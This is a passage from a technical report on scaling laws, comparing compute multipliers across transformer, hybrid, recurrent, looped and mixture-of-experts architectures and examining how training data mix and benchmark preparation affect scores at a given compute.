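Nearly all the curves so far describe transformers, whose layers use attention to draw information from every earlier token. Other architectures replace most of the attention layers with alternatives that need less compute, use only some of their parameters for each token, or run the same layers several times. A developer who switches to one needs to know how far the new curve lies from the old one and whether the gap changes as compute grows.

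### Fixed and growing multipliers

If a developer always divides compute well between parameters and tokens, the loss formula from the first section simplifies to

L = E + A/C^γ

where E is still the unavoidable loss, and A and γ are constants of the architecture. To compare two architectures, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, solve this equation for C in each case and calculate the compute multiplier at a given loss.

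A better architecture may have a lower constant A. Suppose that A is 5% lower and that γ is 0.05 for both architectures. To reach the same loss, the old architecture then needs more compute by a factor of

(1/0.95)^(1/0.05) = (1/0.95)^20 ≈ 2.8

The budget doesn't appear in this expression, so the multiplier is 2.8 at every scale. However, the multiplier depends heavily on γ. The refitted DeepMind constants imply a γ of about 0.18, which makes the same 5% equivalent to only 1.3 times the compute.

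A better architecture may instead have a larger exponent. Suppose that γ is 0.050 for the old architecture and 0.055 for the new one, and that their losses agree at 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the new architecture gets x times that budget, the old one needs x^(0.055/0.050), or x^1.1, times that budget to match it. The multiplier is therefore x^0.1:

| Compute of the new architecture | Multiplier from a 5% lower constant | Multiplier from the larger exponent |
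|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2.8 | 1 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 2.8 | 2 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 | 4 |

Below 10¹⁸ FLOP, the architecture with the larger exponent performs worse than the other, so a developer who tested it only in very small experiments would reject a design that is better at full scale.

If a given loss always produced the same score, a fixed multiplier would shift the whole score curve along the compute axis. A multiplier of 2.8 raises a score from 50% to 59% at the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated. A multiplier that grows with compute also makes the curve steeper, so a forecast based on the old architecture would increasingly underestimate the new one's scores.

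Telling the two cases apart requires precise measurements. Between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, the larger exponent in this example lowers the avoidable loss by only an extra 2.3%. Poor tuning can hide or create a difference that small. Chen and colleagues dispute what they call the conventional wisdom, that architecture generally changes only the constant. Two older comparisons also suggest that this view is too simple.

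### Rankings that changed with scale

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They pretrained each on C4 for the same number of steps and then fine-tuned it on several sets of language tests. These are the scores on one set, SuperGLUE, for three of the architectures:

| Size | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Performer |
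|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 | 48.8 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 | 51.1 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 | 53.4 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 | 52.4 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, was slightly ahead of the plain transformer at the two smallest sizes and behind at the other three, even though its two largest versions needed more operations per pass than the transformers that outperformed them. Performer replaces attention with an approximation whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. It started behind the transformer and improved little with size. From base to large, its loss fell from 2.23 to 2.16, while the transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61.

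Of the architectures tested, the plain transformer improved fastest with scale, although others beat it at particular compute budgets. But Tay and colleagues used the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule for every model, and those settings may have suited the transformer best. Their results are good evidence that small-scale rankings can fail to hold at larger scales, but weaker evidence about what each architecture could achieve with its own tuning.

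The clearest case of a growing multiplier is the LSTM, the architecture that transformers displaced. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million, tuning the learning rate for each architecture. They treated 1.9 as the unavoidable part of every loss, subtracted it, and fitted a power law to the best results. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

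Extending the curves to 2017 compute levels gives a multiplier of about 77. That figure is extrapolated from tiny models, but the growth from 7.9 to 29 is not. A weak LSTM design is unlikely to explain the growth, since the single-layer LSTM in the comparison did better than a two-layer one at both the smallest and the largest size.

Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer by undoing four later refinements: the activation function, the normalisation, the way the model encodes word positions, and the learning-rate schedule. Its curve ran almost parallel to the modern transformer's, so in these experiments the refinements changed only the constant, whereas replacing LSTMs with transformers changed the exponent.

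Even fixed multipliers can't simply be multiplied together to get the total gain. Multiplying the separate gains from each change predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. A developer who combines published improvements this way will overestimate the total gain.

These results also bear on a well-known estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a factor of less than 100 at small scale. Their extrapolations to 2023 compute levels account for a factor of 3,360, by far the largest part of which comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Because the gain depends on scale, an efficiency multiplier means little without the compute budget it applies to.

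### Hybrid models

Recent alternatives to the transformer keep some attention and replace the rest with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer, like an LSTM, compresses the text so far into a fixed-size state, so it uses the same amount of compute per token however long the text becomes. The modern versions can also process many tokens in parallel during training, which an LSTM cannot.

The Allen Institute for AI ran one of the most careful comparisons. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, replaced three of every four attention layers in the Olmo 3 design with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer. They trained the transformer, the hybrid and a purely recurrent model at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on identical data and with the same optimiser settings. They measured the loss of each model at five points, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, and fitted Hoffmann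 and colleagues' formula to the 35 results for each architecture:

| Architecture | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Purely recurrent | 0.183 | 0.227 |

R² was at least 0.998 for all three, so the loss of each architecture follows a regular curve. The estimated exponents differ, but their confidence intervals are wide and overlap. Merrill and colleagues therefore set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture and refitted the remaining constants. The refitted constant in the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0), which means the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to bring the data term down to the same value. The other constants did not differ clearly.

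This supports a fixed advantage, but only because the second fit sets the exponents equal. Merrill and colleagues also project that the hybrid's token saving will grow from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. Those figures come from the first fit, in which the differences between the exponents can't be distinguished from noise. At 10²² FLOP, the same fit predicts a loss 0.042 lower for the hybrid, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The experiment is compatible with a growing advantage, a fixed one, or none at that scale.

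Olmo Hybrid 7B and the transformer Olmo 3 7B allow a more direct comparison between larger models. They have 7.0 and 6.8 billion parameters, and each trained on nearly 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a multiplier of about 1.5, and matched the transformer's MMLU score with 49% fewer, a multiplier of about 2. This is one pair of runs, and the team changed a few minor settings as well as the architecture, but few comparisons between architectures use this much compute.

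Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, compared five designs at Meta. They gave each about 1 billion parameters and 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP:

| Architecture | Training tokens | Loss | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 60 billion | 2.750 | 52.0% |
| Transformer with mostly short-range attention | 71 billion | 2.724 | 53.8% |
| Mamba (no attention) | 73 billion | 2.736 | 53.5% |
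| Hybrid, alternating layers | 73 billion | 2.716 | 54.0% |
| Hybrid, both mechanisms within a layer | 72 billion | 2.709 | 54.9% |

Mamba is a state-space model, a type of recurrent architecture. At equal compute, it beats the transformer because it uses less compute per token and so trains on more tokens. When both trained on 60 billion tokens, the transformer had the lower loss, 2.750 against 2.758. The hybrids had the lowest loss in both comparisons.

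The usual compute formula, 6ND, gives nearly the same training compute for the transformer and Mamba, about 3.5 × 10²⁰ and 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for 60 billion tokens. The full counts are 4.5 × 10²⁰ for the transformer and 3.7 × 10²⁰ for Mamba. The formula misses this difference because it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is substantial when models train on texts of 8,000 tokens, as these did.

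The best way to divide compute between model size and training data also depends on the architecture. Bae and colleagues found that transformers did best with about 20 tokens per parameter, Mamba did best with larger models and less data, and hybrids fell in between. A test that uses the same ratio for all architectures therefore favours whichever one the ratio suits.

A hybrid's performance also depends on the ratio and order of its layers. Equal numbers of attention and Mamba layers gave the lowest loss among the alternating designs, while putting an attention layer at the front made the model worse than either pure architecture. A multiplier for one hybrid therefore may not apply to another.

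### Growing and looping

The strongest recent case for a changed exponent comes from work published in September 2026 by Chen and colleagues at New York University and Q Labs. They divided a transformer into an opening block, a core and a closing block, and varied how the model used the core. In a looped model, each token passes through the same core several times. In a model with untied weights, each pass has its own parameters. In a growing model, training starts with two passes through the core and switches to four between halfway and four-fifths of the way through.

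All these variants also have what Chen and colleagues call a boundary operator. Between passes, it rescales the model's internal representation of the text and adds back the output of the opening block. This is meant to keep later layers useful, because in ordinary deep transformers each layer contributes less and less relative to what earlier layers have added.

They trained each variant on web text at budgets of about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and measured its multiplier over a standard transformer:

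| Variant | At 10¹⁸ FLOP | At 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More layers, nothing else changed | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Two untied passes | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Growing, shared weights | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Growing, untied weights | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The gain from extra layers stays fixed as compute increases, while the other four gains grow slowly. For the best variant, the multiplier increased by a factor of 1.19 over a hundredfold increase in compute, which requires an exponent only about 4% larger than the standard transformer's.

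A difference this small is credible only if every architecture was tuned well, so Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate, tokens per parameter and other settings separately for each one. When they used the standard transformer's settings for the model with only the boundary operator, its exponent was no better than the transformer's. Earlier studies that used the same settings for every architecture could therefore have missed real differences.

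A model that grew during training to 7.4 billion parameters served as a test of the extrapolation. It used 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the largest budget in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted, and its score on CORE, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.387 against a forecast of 0.384. The fitted curves put its multiplier at 1.8 and project 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. When models are matched by CORE score instead of loss, the projected multiplier rises from 2.5 at the level of the smallest GPT-3 model in the comparison to 3.5 at that of the largest.

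The test run supports only the growing model's side of those ratios. That model's curve continues as expected for another factor of eight in compute, but the standard transformer's performance at that budget is still an extrapolation. The projection to 10²⁵ FLOP extends both curves by a further factor of 8,000.

The model also matched GPT-3 13B on CORE with about a twentieth of the compute. Chen and colleagues warn that the two models were trained on different data and that the GPT-3 score is an estimate from another evaluation. They project that the growing architecture accounts for a factor of no more than 3.5, so the remaining factor of at least five must come from something else, such as better data or a better optimiser.

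The best architecture can also depend on how much text is available. With fresh text, one or two passes through a shared core were best at every compute budget. When Chen and colleagues instead trained models ten times on the same 100 million tokens, the best number of passes through the core rose from about one to about seven as compute grew. Reaching the same loss there took 2.2 times less compute by adding passes than by enlarging the model, probably because extra passes add no parameters that could memorise the repeated text.

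### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, training compute doesn't depend on total size in the way 6ND assumes. The model's layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. N therefore counts only the parameters that are active for each token.

The formula 6ND assumes 6 operations per active parameter for each token. It omits attention operations, which can be a large share of the total. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, trained more than 670 mixture-of-experts models with 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and counted the operations exactly. Their designs used 7 to 17 operations per active parameter for each token, so 6ND would capture only 35% to 86% of the compute. The omission is unusually large here because the models were small and had a context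 of 8,192 tokens.

Estimating training compute from the number of stored parameters is also inaccurate for looped models, which pass each token through the same core layers several times. If a token passes through the core four times, the estimate misses three quarters of the core's compute.

Compute alone is not enough to describe a mixture-of-experts model. Wan and colleagues compare three designs that use almost the same number of operations per token but have between 5.3 and 10 billion total parameters. The parameters that are inactive for one token still take up memory, and they store knowledge the model can use for other tokens. An architecture can therefore look efficient in FLOP because it uses more of another resource, such as memory.

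Bae and colleagues measured the gain at equal compute. They replaced the ordinary feed-forward layers of their 1-billion-parameter models with one expert that every token uses and eight others, of which the router picks one. The number of active parameters stayed the same, while the total rose to between 3.3 and 3.8 billion. All models trained on 60 billion tokens:

| Architecture | Loss without experts | Loss with experts | Score without experts | Score with experts |
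|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.750 | 2.656 | 52.0% | 55.8% |
| Mamba | 2.758 | 2.673 | 52.3% | 55.0% |
| Hybrid, alternating layers | 2.735 | 2.653 | 53.3% | 56.0% |
| Hybrid, both within a layer | 2.728 | 2.648 | 54.7% | 56.9% |

They summarise the gain as a 0.08 drop in loss and a 4-point rise in accuracy. The loss figure fits all four architectures, but only the transformer's accuracy rose by close to 4 points, compared with 2 to 3 for the others. A drop in loss equal to the transformer's would take about 1.8 times the compute, according to the refitted DeepMind formula. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from different data, but it is close to the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier studies.

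Whether this advantage grows with scale is unsettled. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives an upper limit on the error of such models. It contains three terms:

- one that shrinks as the number of active parameters grows, at the same rate as for a dense network;
- one equal to the number of active parameters divided by the number of training examples;
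- one for the difficulty of learning which experts to use, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts.

On this account, mixture-of-experts models have the same scaling exponents as dense models when one counts active parameters, and extra experts mainly change the constants. But Zoubeirou a Mayaki presents the limit as a worst case, and real models may do better. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier scaling law that predicts a growing advantage for mixtures of experts over dense transformers.

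Wan and colleagues found that as compute grew, a wider range of designs came close to the lowest loss. If that continues beyond 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the exact arrangement of experts and layers will matter less at the scale of leading models than it does in small experiments, so large models should be easier to predict.

### Does equal loss mean equal scores?

Most of these comparisons measure loss. A developer can use them to predict benchmark scores only if two architectures with the same loss also get the same scores, and sometimes they don't.

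Tay and colleagues found large gaps. Their biggest Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, had a loss of 1.61, exactly the same as the large plain transformer. It scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, and the plain transformer scored 78.3. In ALBERT, an architecture that uses the same parameters in every layer, the two measures moved in opposite directions. As the model grew, its loss improved from 2.36 to 2.20 while its SuperGLUE score fell from 62.0 to 54.1. (Tay and colleagues note that their version of ALBERT shared even more parameters than usual, which may partly explain why it scaled so badly.)

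Retrieval from long texts shows a more current difference. Bae and colleagues fine-tuned their equal-compute models on two question-answering tests, TriviaQA and SQuAD, and on GovReport, which requires summaries of long government documents:

| Architecture | TriviaQA | SQuAD | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 51.9 | 54.7 | 20.6 |
| Transformer with mostly short-range attention | 52.0 | 48.6 | 18.9 |
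| Mamba | 36.5 | 55.6 | 13.1 |
| Hybrid, alternating layers | 51.7 | 54.9 | 19.6 |
| Hybrid, both within a layer | 51.0 | 55.4 | 20.8 |

Mamba had a lower loss than the transformer, a better average on the five standard tests, and a slightly higher score on SQuAD, but it scored 15 points lower on TriviaQA. A single compute multiplier can't describe both its lead on the other tests and its deficit on TriviaQA.

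In another test, Bae and colleagues hid a seven-digit number in a long text and asked each model for it. Mamba often failed when the number was far back. The transformer failed once the text was longer than the 8,000 tokens it had trained on. Both hybrids still did well at about 1.5 times that length.

The cause is probably the fixed size of the recurrent state. Attention keeps a record of every token, whereas a recurrent layer keeps only some of the information, selected before the question appears. Merrill and colleagues isolated this weakness with short artificial programs. The transformer was almost always right when recalling one entry from a list of 128 bits, while the purely recurrent model was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The recurrent model was almost perfect at following a long series of updates to a variable, which the transformer did badly. The hybrid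 could do both tasks.

Average loss hides such differences because few tokens in ordinary text depend on exactly recalling something from thousands of tokens earlier. A model can fail on nearly all of those tokens and still have a low average loss.

Olmo Hybrid shows a milder version of the same problem. After pretraining, it had a lower loss than Olmo 3 7B and scored about 3 to 4 points higher on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but 2.5 points lower on code. After a further stage of training on selected data, it led in every category, though that stage differed slightly between the two models, so the architecture may not explain its whole lead. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, Olmo 3 led by 3 points at 4,000 tokens and the hybrid led by 6 points at 64,000 when both used the same method for extending the context.

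Results for mixture-of-experts models are also mixed. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, lower loss came with higher scores. In Tay and colleagues' older experiments, the base version of Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, had a loss 0.09 lower than the plain transformer with about the same compute, but scored almost the same on SuperGLUE (74.1 against 74.0). Wan and colleagues cite research suggesting that the benefit depends on whether a task requires memorised facts or reasoning.

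Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found no conflict between loss and benchmark scores, and their best growing model did slightly better on benchmarks than its loss would suggest. All their variants kept full attention. Loss therefore seems to predict scores most reliably across architectures that give the model the same access to earlier text, though no study here tests this directly.

### Small experiments and one-sided surveys

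Controlled comparisons have only been done far below the scale of leading models. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, Chen and colleagues' main series went up to about 10²⁰ FLOP, and Merrill and colleagues' series went up to about 10²¹. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies have trained hybrids at a much larger scale, on up to 36 trillion tokens according to Merrill and colleagues, but they did not train otherwise identical transformers for comparison.

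Extrapolation can't yet reliably predict which architecture will perform better at larger scales. Merrill and colleagues' curves predicted the loss of both 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3%, even across a more than 200-fold increase in compute. For Olmo 3 32B, the predicted loss was off by 0.03. That is about the same as the difference in loss between the 7-billion-parameter hybrid and transformer, so an error of this size could reverse the predicted ranking of the two architectures.

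Comparing released models doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (Mitra, Karami and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mamba-2, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 36.3% on MMLU, while the transformer Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion, scored 61.1%. The study matched the models by size but not by training data or compute, so the 25-point gap can't be attributed to architecture. In Bae and colleagues' matched experiment, the Mamba architecture scored 1.5 points higher than the transformer on standard tests.

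The large surveys in the second section can't settle the question either, because the models in them are mainly transformers. All seven families in that section's table of slopes are also transformers. A strong correlation between compute and scores in these surveys shows that the relationship holds among transformers from different developers, but it provides little evidence about other architectures.

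A modern architecture's advantage would also be hard to see in such data. Matched comparisons of recent designs mostly give multipliers between 1.1 and 2, whereas Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap between strong and weak models from the same company and period. Replacing the transformer with a current alternative changes the performance gained from a given amount of compute by much less than developers' other choices do.

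## How does the training data change the score that compute buys?

Pythia-12B and phi-2 used the same training compute but learned from very different texts, and their MMLU scores differ by 32 points. Training text can change both the loss a model reaches with a given amount of compute and the score it gets at a given loss.

The second effect occurs because loss is an average over many kinds of text. A model trained on a lot of school science and little sports news can have the same average loss as one trained on the opposite mix, yet answer more science questions correctly. A compute multiplier based on loss does not capture this difference in science scores.

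### Equal loss, different results

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which parts of a training recipe change the relationship between losses on different texts. They trained Llama-style transformers and Mamba models, changing the recipe step by step, and added published models from other developers, for a total of over 6,000 snapshots of models in training. For each snapshot, they measured the loss on general text (validation loss) and on the correct answers to nine benchmarks (test loss).

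The two losses followed the same kind of curve in nearly every set-up:

test loss = K × (validation loss − E_v)^κ + E_t

K and κ are fitted constants. E_v and E_t are the lowest losses the model could ever reach on the general text and on the benchmark, and both depend on the training data. For example, if the training text contains hardly any code, E_t for a programming test will be high, and extra compute can't push the loss below that level.

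Changing the training data moved this curve a lot. Even removing duplicates from the Pile, a widely used text collection, shifted it slightly. A new tokenizer or architecture usually made little difference, and model size, context length and optimiser settings made almost none. The paper shows these effects mainly in charts, but it also lists losses for matched models, which give an idea of how large the effects are. The four models below each have about 420 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens, using roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. FineWeb-Edu is a set of web pages selected for educational value, and C4 is a more general set of web pages.

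| Model and training data | Average validation loss | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 4.78 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 3.88 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models have the same validation loss, but their average test losses differ by 0.74. Replacing Llama with Mamba changes the average test loss by only 0.16 on FineWeb-Edu and 0.03 on C4.

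These averages combine very different results on individual tests, though. More than four fifths of the 0.74 comes from MMLU, and C4 is the better choice for HellaSwag and PIQA. On ARC-Easy, switching from Llama to Mamba with FineWeb-Edu as the training data changes the loss by 0.46, almost as much as switching the Llama model's data to C4 (0.52). The claim that architecture hardly matters is therefore better supported for averages than for single tests. That claim also concerns short questions, so it doesn't contradict Mamba's trouble with long texts in the previous section.

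A developer can't compare datasets by each model's loss on held-out text from its own dataset either. A Llama model of the same size, trained on a version of the Pile without copyrighted material, had a loss of 2.75 on that measure, better than the FineWeb-Edu model's 2.90. But the Pile model's average test loss was 4.68, far worse than the FineWeb-Edu model's 4.04.

All these results concern loss, not accuracy. Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, although its loss on that benchmark followed the curve. Still, Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding in their work on small-scale experiments. They assume that with fixed data a lower loss means a more capable model, and expect research that varies the data to need different techniques.

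### Can small models pick the best data?

The usual technique is to train small models on each candidate dataset and keep the dataset that scores best. To test it, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 datasets. They made these from popular text collections by mixing them, filtering them, removing duplicates or leaving out sources such as code. For each dataset they trained 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds and 100 tokens per parameter. (At the smaller sizes, two of the three runs stopped a quarter of the way through.)

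Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 datasets in pairs, 300 in all, and counted how often the dataset that did better at a small model size also did better at 1 billion parameters, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The better dataset at 150 million parameters was also the better one at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Because the number of training tokens grows with the number of parameters, training a 150-million-parameter model takes only about 2% of the compute needed for the larger one.

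Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating each dataset's score from several small models, and for the same compute, none beat simply ranking the datasets by their scores at one small size. This is a little surprising, because a ranking at one size can't show that one dataset's curve will overtake another's. They often saw curves cross, although they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. But curve fitting extrapolates each dataset's score separately, and an error of a point or two is enough to reverse the order of two similar datasets.

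The benchmarks differed widely in how much compute a reliable choice required:

- **ARC-Easy** gave useful rankings with about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. ARC-Challenge and MMLU were also cheap to predict.
- **HellaSwag** needed far more compute before the small models' rankings meant much.
- **Social IQa and Winogrande** were insensitive to the data until the models reached a certain amount of compute.
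- **BoolQ** gave rankings better than chance only when the researchers used unfinished versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

How reliably a benchmark picks the better dataset depends largely on how far apart the datasets' scores are and how much one dataset's score varies between runs. Suppose two datasets have true scores 2 points apart, and each run has a standard deviation of 2 points, about the highest the study found for its largest models. One run per dataset will pick the better one only 76% of the time. MMLU did well because its scores varied little between runs, and ARC-Easy did well because the datasets' scores were far apart.

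Changing how small models are scored can make their rankings more accurate. When they were ranked by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, the rankings were over 80% accurate on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. This took 0.01% of the target compute, about what a model with 10 million parameters uses. Rankings by ordinary accuracy had been close to useless on the programming tests, because the tasks were too hard for the small models.

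On GSM8K and another mathematics test, no measure of the small models' performance predicted which dataset would give the large model the best accuracy. But when the researchers judged the large models by probability too, the small models predicted the best dataset more than 80% of the time. The data evidently affected mathematical performance in a predictable way, but accuracy at 1 billion parameters was probably still too low to show it.

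### What the data add to size and token count

DataDecide's largest models used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far less than most published models. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) looked for the influence of data in 92 published base models with up to 110 billion parameters. They recorded what developers had disclosed about each model's architecture, including the number of layers and the type of attention, and about its training data, including the shares of web text, code, books, reference works and academic papers.

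Many developers don't publish their data mix, so the researchers also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and used another language model to sort them by type. For models with known training data, the share of web-like text in the output correlated closely with the share in their training data (0.92), but the correlation for books was only 0.37.

They then trained decision trees to predict benchmark scores. One version used only the number of parameters and tokens, while the other could also use the remaining features. Both predicted the scores of models left out of the fitting. The table gives their mean absolute errors in percentage points, along with the error from always guessing the median score. The R² column comes from the paper's appendix and belongs to a separate power law in parameters and tokens, modelled on Kaplan and colleagues' formula:

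| Benchmark | R² of power law | Error, median guess | Error, size and tokens | Error, all features | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 0.55 | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| HellaSwag | 0.80 | 12.26 | 3.93 | 3.18 | 19% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.29 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 | 17% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.82 | 13.23 | 4.36 | 3.67 | 16% |
| GSM8K | 0.85 | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval | 0.61 | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
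| MMLU (five examples) | 0.80 | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |
| Winogrande | 0.80 | 10.14 | 3.39 | 3.09 | 9% |

Across all the researchers' tests, the extra features reduced the error by 3% to 28%. The smallest reduction was on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test that they scored by the model's probabilities instead of its accuracy. The R² values for the remaining tests in the appendix were 0.70 for MathQA, 0.50 for LogiQA2, a logic test, and 0.61 and 0.41 for ANLI and XNLI, which test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

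The gains are modest in points. The largest is 2.7, on LAMBADA, and most are around 1 or less. Compared with always guessing the median score, predicting from model size and token count cuts the error by about two thirds on HellaSwag and MMLU, but by less than a third on HumanEval.

GSM8K scores are widely spread, so the benchmark has the highest R² in the table but also some of the larger errors. TruthfulQA, where most models score about the same, has the lowest R² and the smallest errors.

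The shape of the fitted function also affects the prediction error. On GSM8K, a straight-line fit to the logarithms of parameters and tokens missed by 11.03 points, while decision trees using the same two numbers missed by 6.04. That improvement is five times the gain from adding all the data and architecture features. A straight line can't describe a score that stays near its minimum and then climbs, so part of the apparent effect of data in a crude fit may come from using the wrong curve.

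Liu and colleagues probably overstate the gains somewhat, because they appear to have chosen and evaluated the features on the same 92 models. At each step, they added the feature that most reduced the prediction error. Their p-values, as low as 10⁻²², come from repeating this procedure with 50 random seeds, so they show that the gain is stable for these models but not that it would hold for new ones.

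### How much code is best?

The share of code was among the most useful data features, and the procedure selected it for seven of the thirteen test settings. Models trained on a larger share of code scored higher on HumanEval but lower on tests of language and common sense. Above roughly 20–25% code, the gain in programming came with clearly lower scores on those other tests. Liu and colleagues suggest 15–25% code as a compromise, and about 8% for a developer interested only in language tasks.

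The sample includes extreme cases such as Salesforce's CodeGen models and small models that the researchers trained on up to 100% code. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, so a model trained only on code will do badly on them whatever its size. This may explain why LAMBADA gained most from the extra features.

To check the trade-off, Liu and colleagues trained models with 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each, changing only the mix. These are the losses on the answers:

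| Share of code | HumanEval | LAMBADA | Winogrande | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.533 | 3.406 | 3.944 | 3.620 | 2.300 |
| 20% | 1.350 | 3.419 | 3.989 | 3.685 | 2.293 |
| 25% | 1.331 | 3.426 | 3.966 | 3.651 | 2.295 |

Raising the share of code in the training data from 10% to 20% clearly helped programming, and raising it to 25% added little. The harm to language tasks is less certain, because the drops in Winogrande and ARC-Challenge scores grew and then partly shrank, whereas a steady trade-off would have kept them growing. Code had practically no effect on GSM8K, at least at this small scale.

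In a second check, published models whose unprompted writing looked more like web text scored lower on TruthfulQA. In the new runs, accuracy was 28.9% with 30% web text and 28.0% with 90%. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference could easily be chance.

### Why associations among published models don't prove causes

Developers who change the training data usually change other things too. Newer models tend to have more carefully chosen text, longer training and newer architectural components, so each of these will correlate with higher scores even if only one of them helps.

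In Liu and colleagues' data, models that use grouped-query attention score 3.4 points higher after adjustment for size, token count and one kind of publication bias. But developers use grouped-query attention to save memory when the model runs, not to make it more accurate, so it is more likely a sign that a model is recent than a cause of the higher score. Liu and colleagues warn of such time effects, and of selection, since developers are more likely to release models that turned out well.

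The language of the training data is another example. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared models trained mainly on English with models trained on English and Chinese. At equal compute, the bilingual models were 9 points ahead on MMLU and 12 points ahead on GSM8K, although both tests are in English. The lead disappeared after every model received the same extra training, so something in the training recipes other than the Chinese text must have produced it.

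### Practising for the test

Their study focused on that extra training. They suspected that newer models score higher largely because developers prepare them for the kinds of tasks used in benchmarks. Some developers add instructions and answers to the pretraining data, or rewrite ordinary text as questions. Others choose their data mix by its effect on benchmark scores. They call all of these practices "training on the test task".

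The comparison covered 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. The regression equation was:

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is training compute, and c is the amount of compute at which scores begin to rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how many points higher newer models score at equal compute. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

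Next, the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare the models for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the difference between the groups shrank to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. After this fine-tuning, compute alone predicted the scores very well, with R² rising from 0.94 to 0.99 on MMLU and from 0.90 to 0.96 on GSM8K.

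The researchers also created the gap on purpose by fine-tuning only some of the older models, which then scored 9 points higher than the others on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. The lead disappeared when they then fine-tuned both groups.

The format of the questions had the same effect. These are the gaps between newer and older models at equal compute, in points, for the two answer formats described in the third section:

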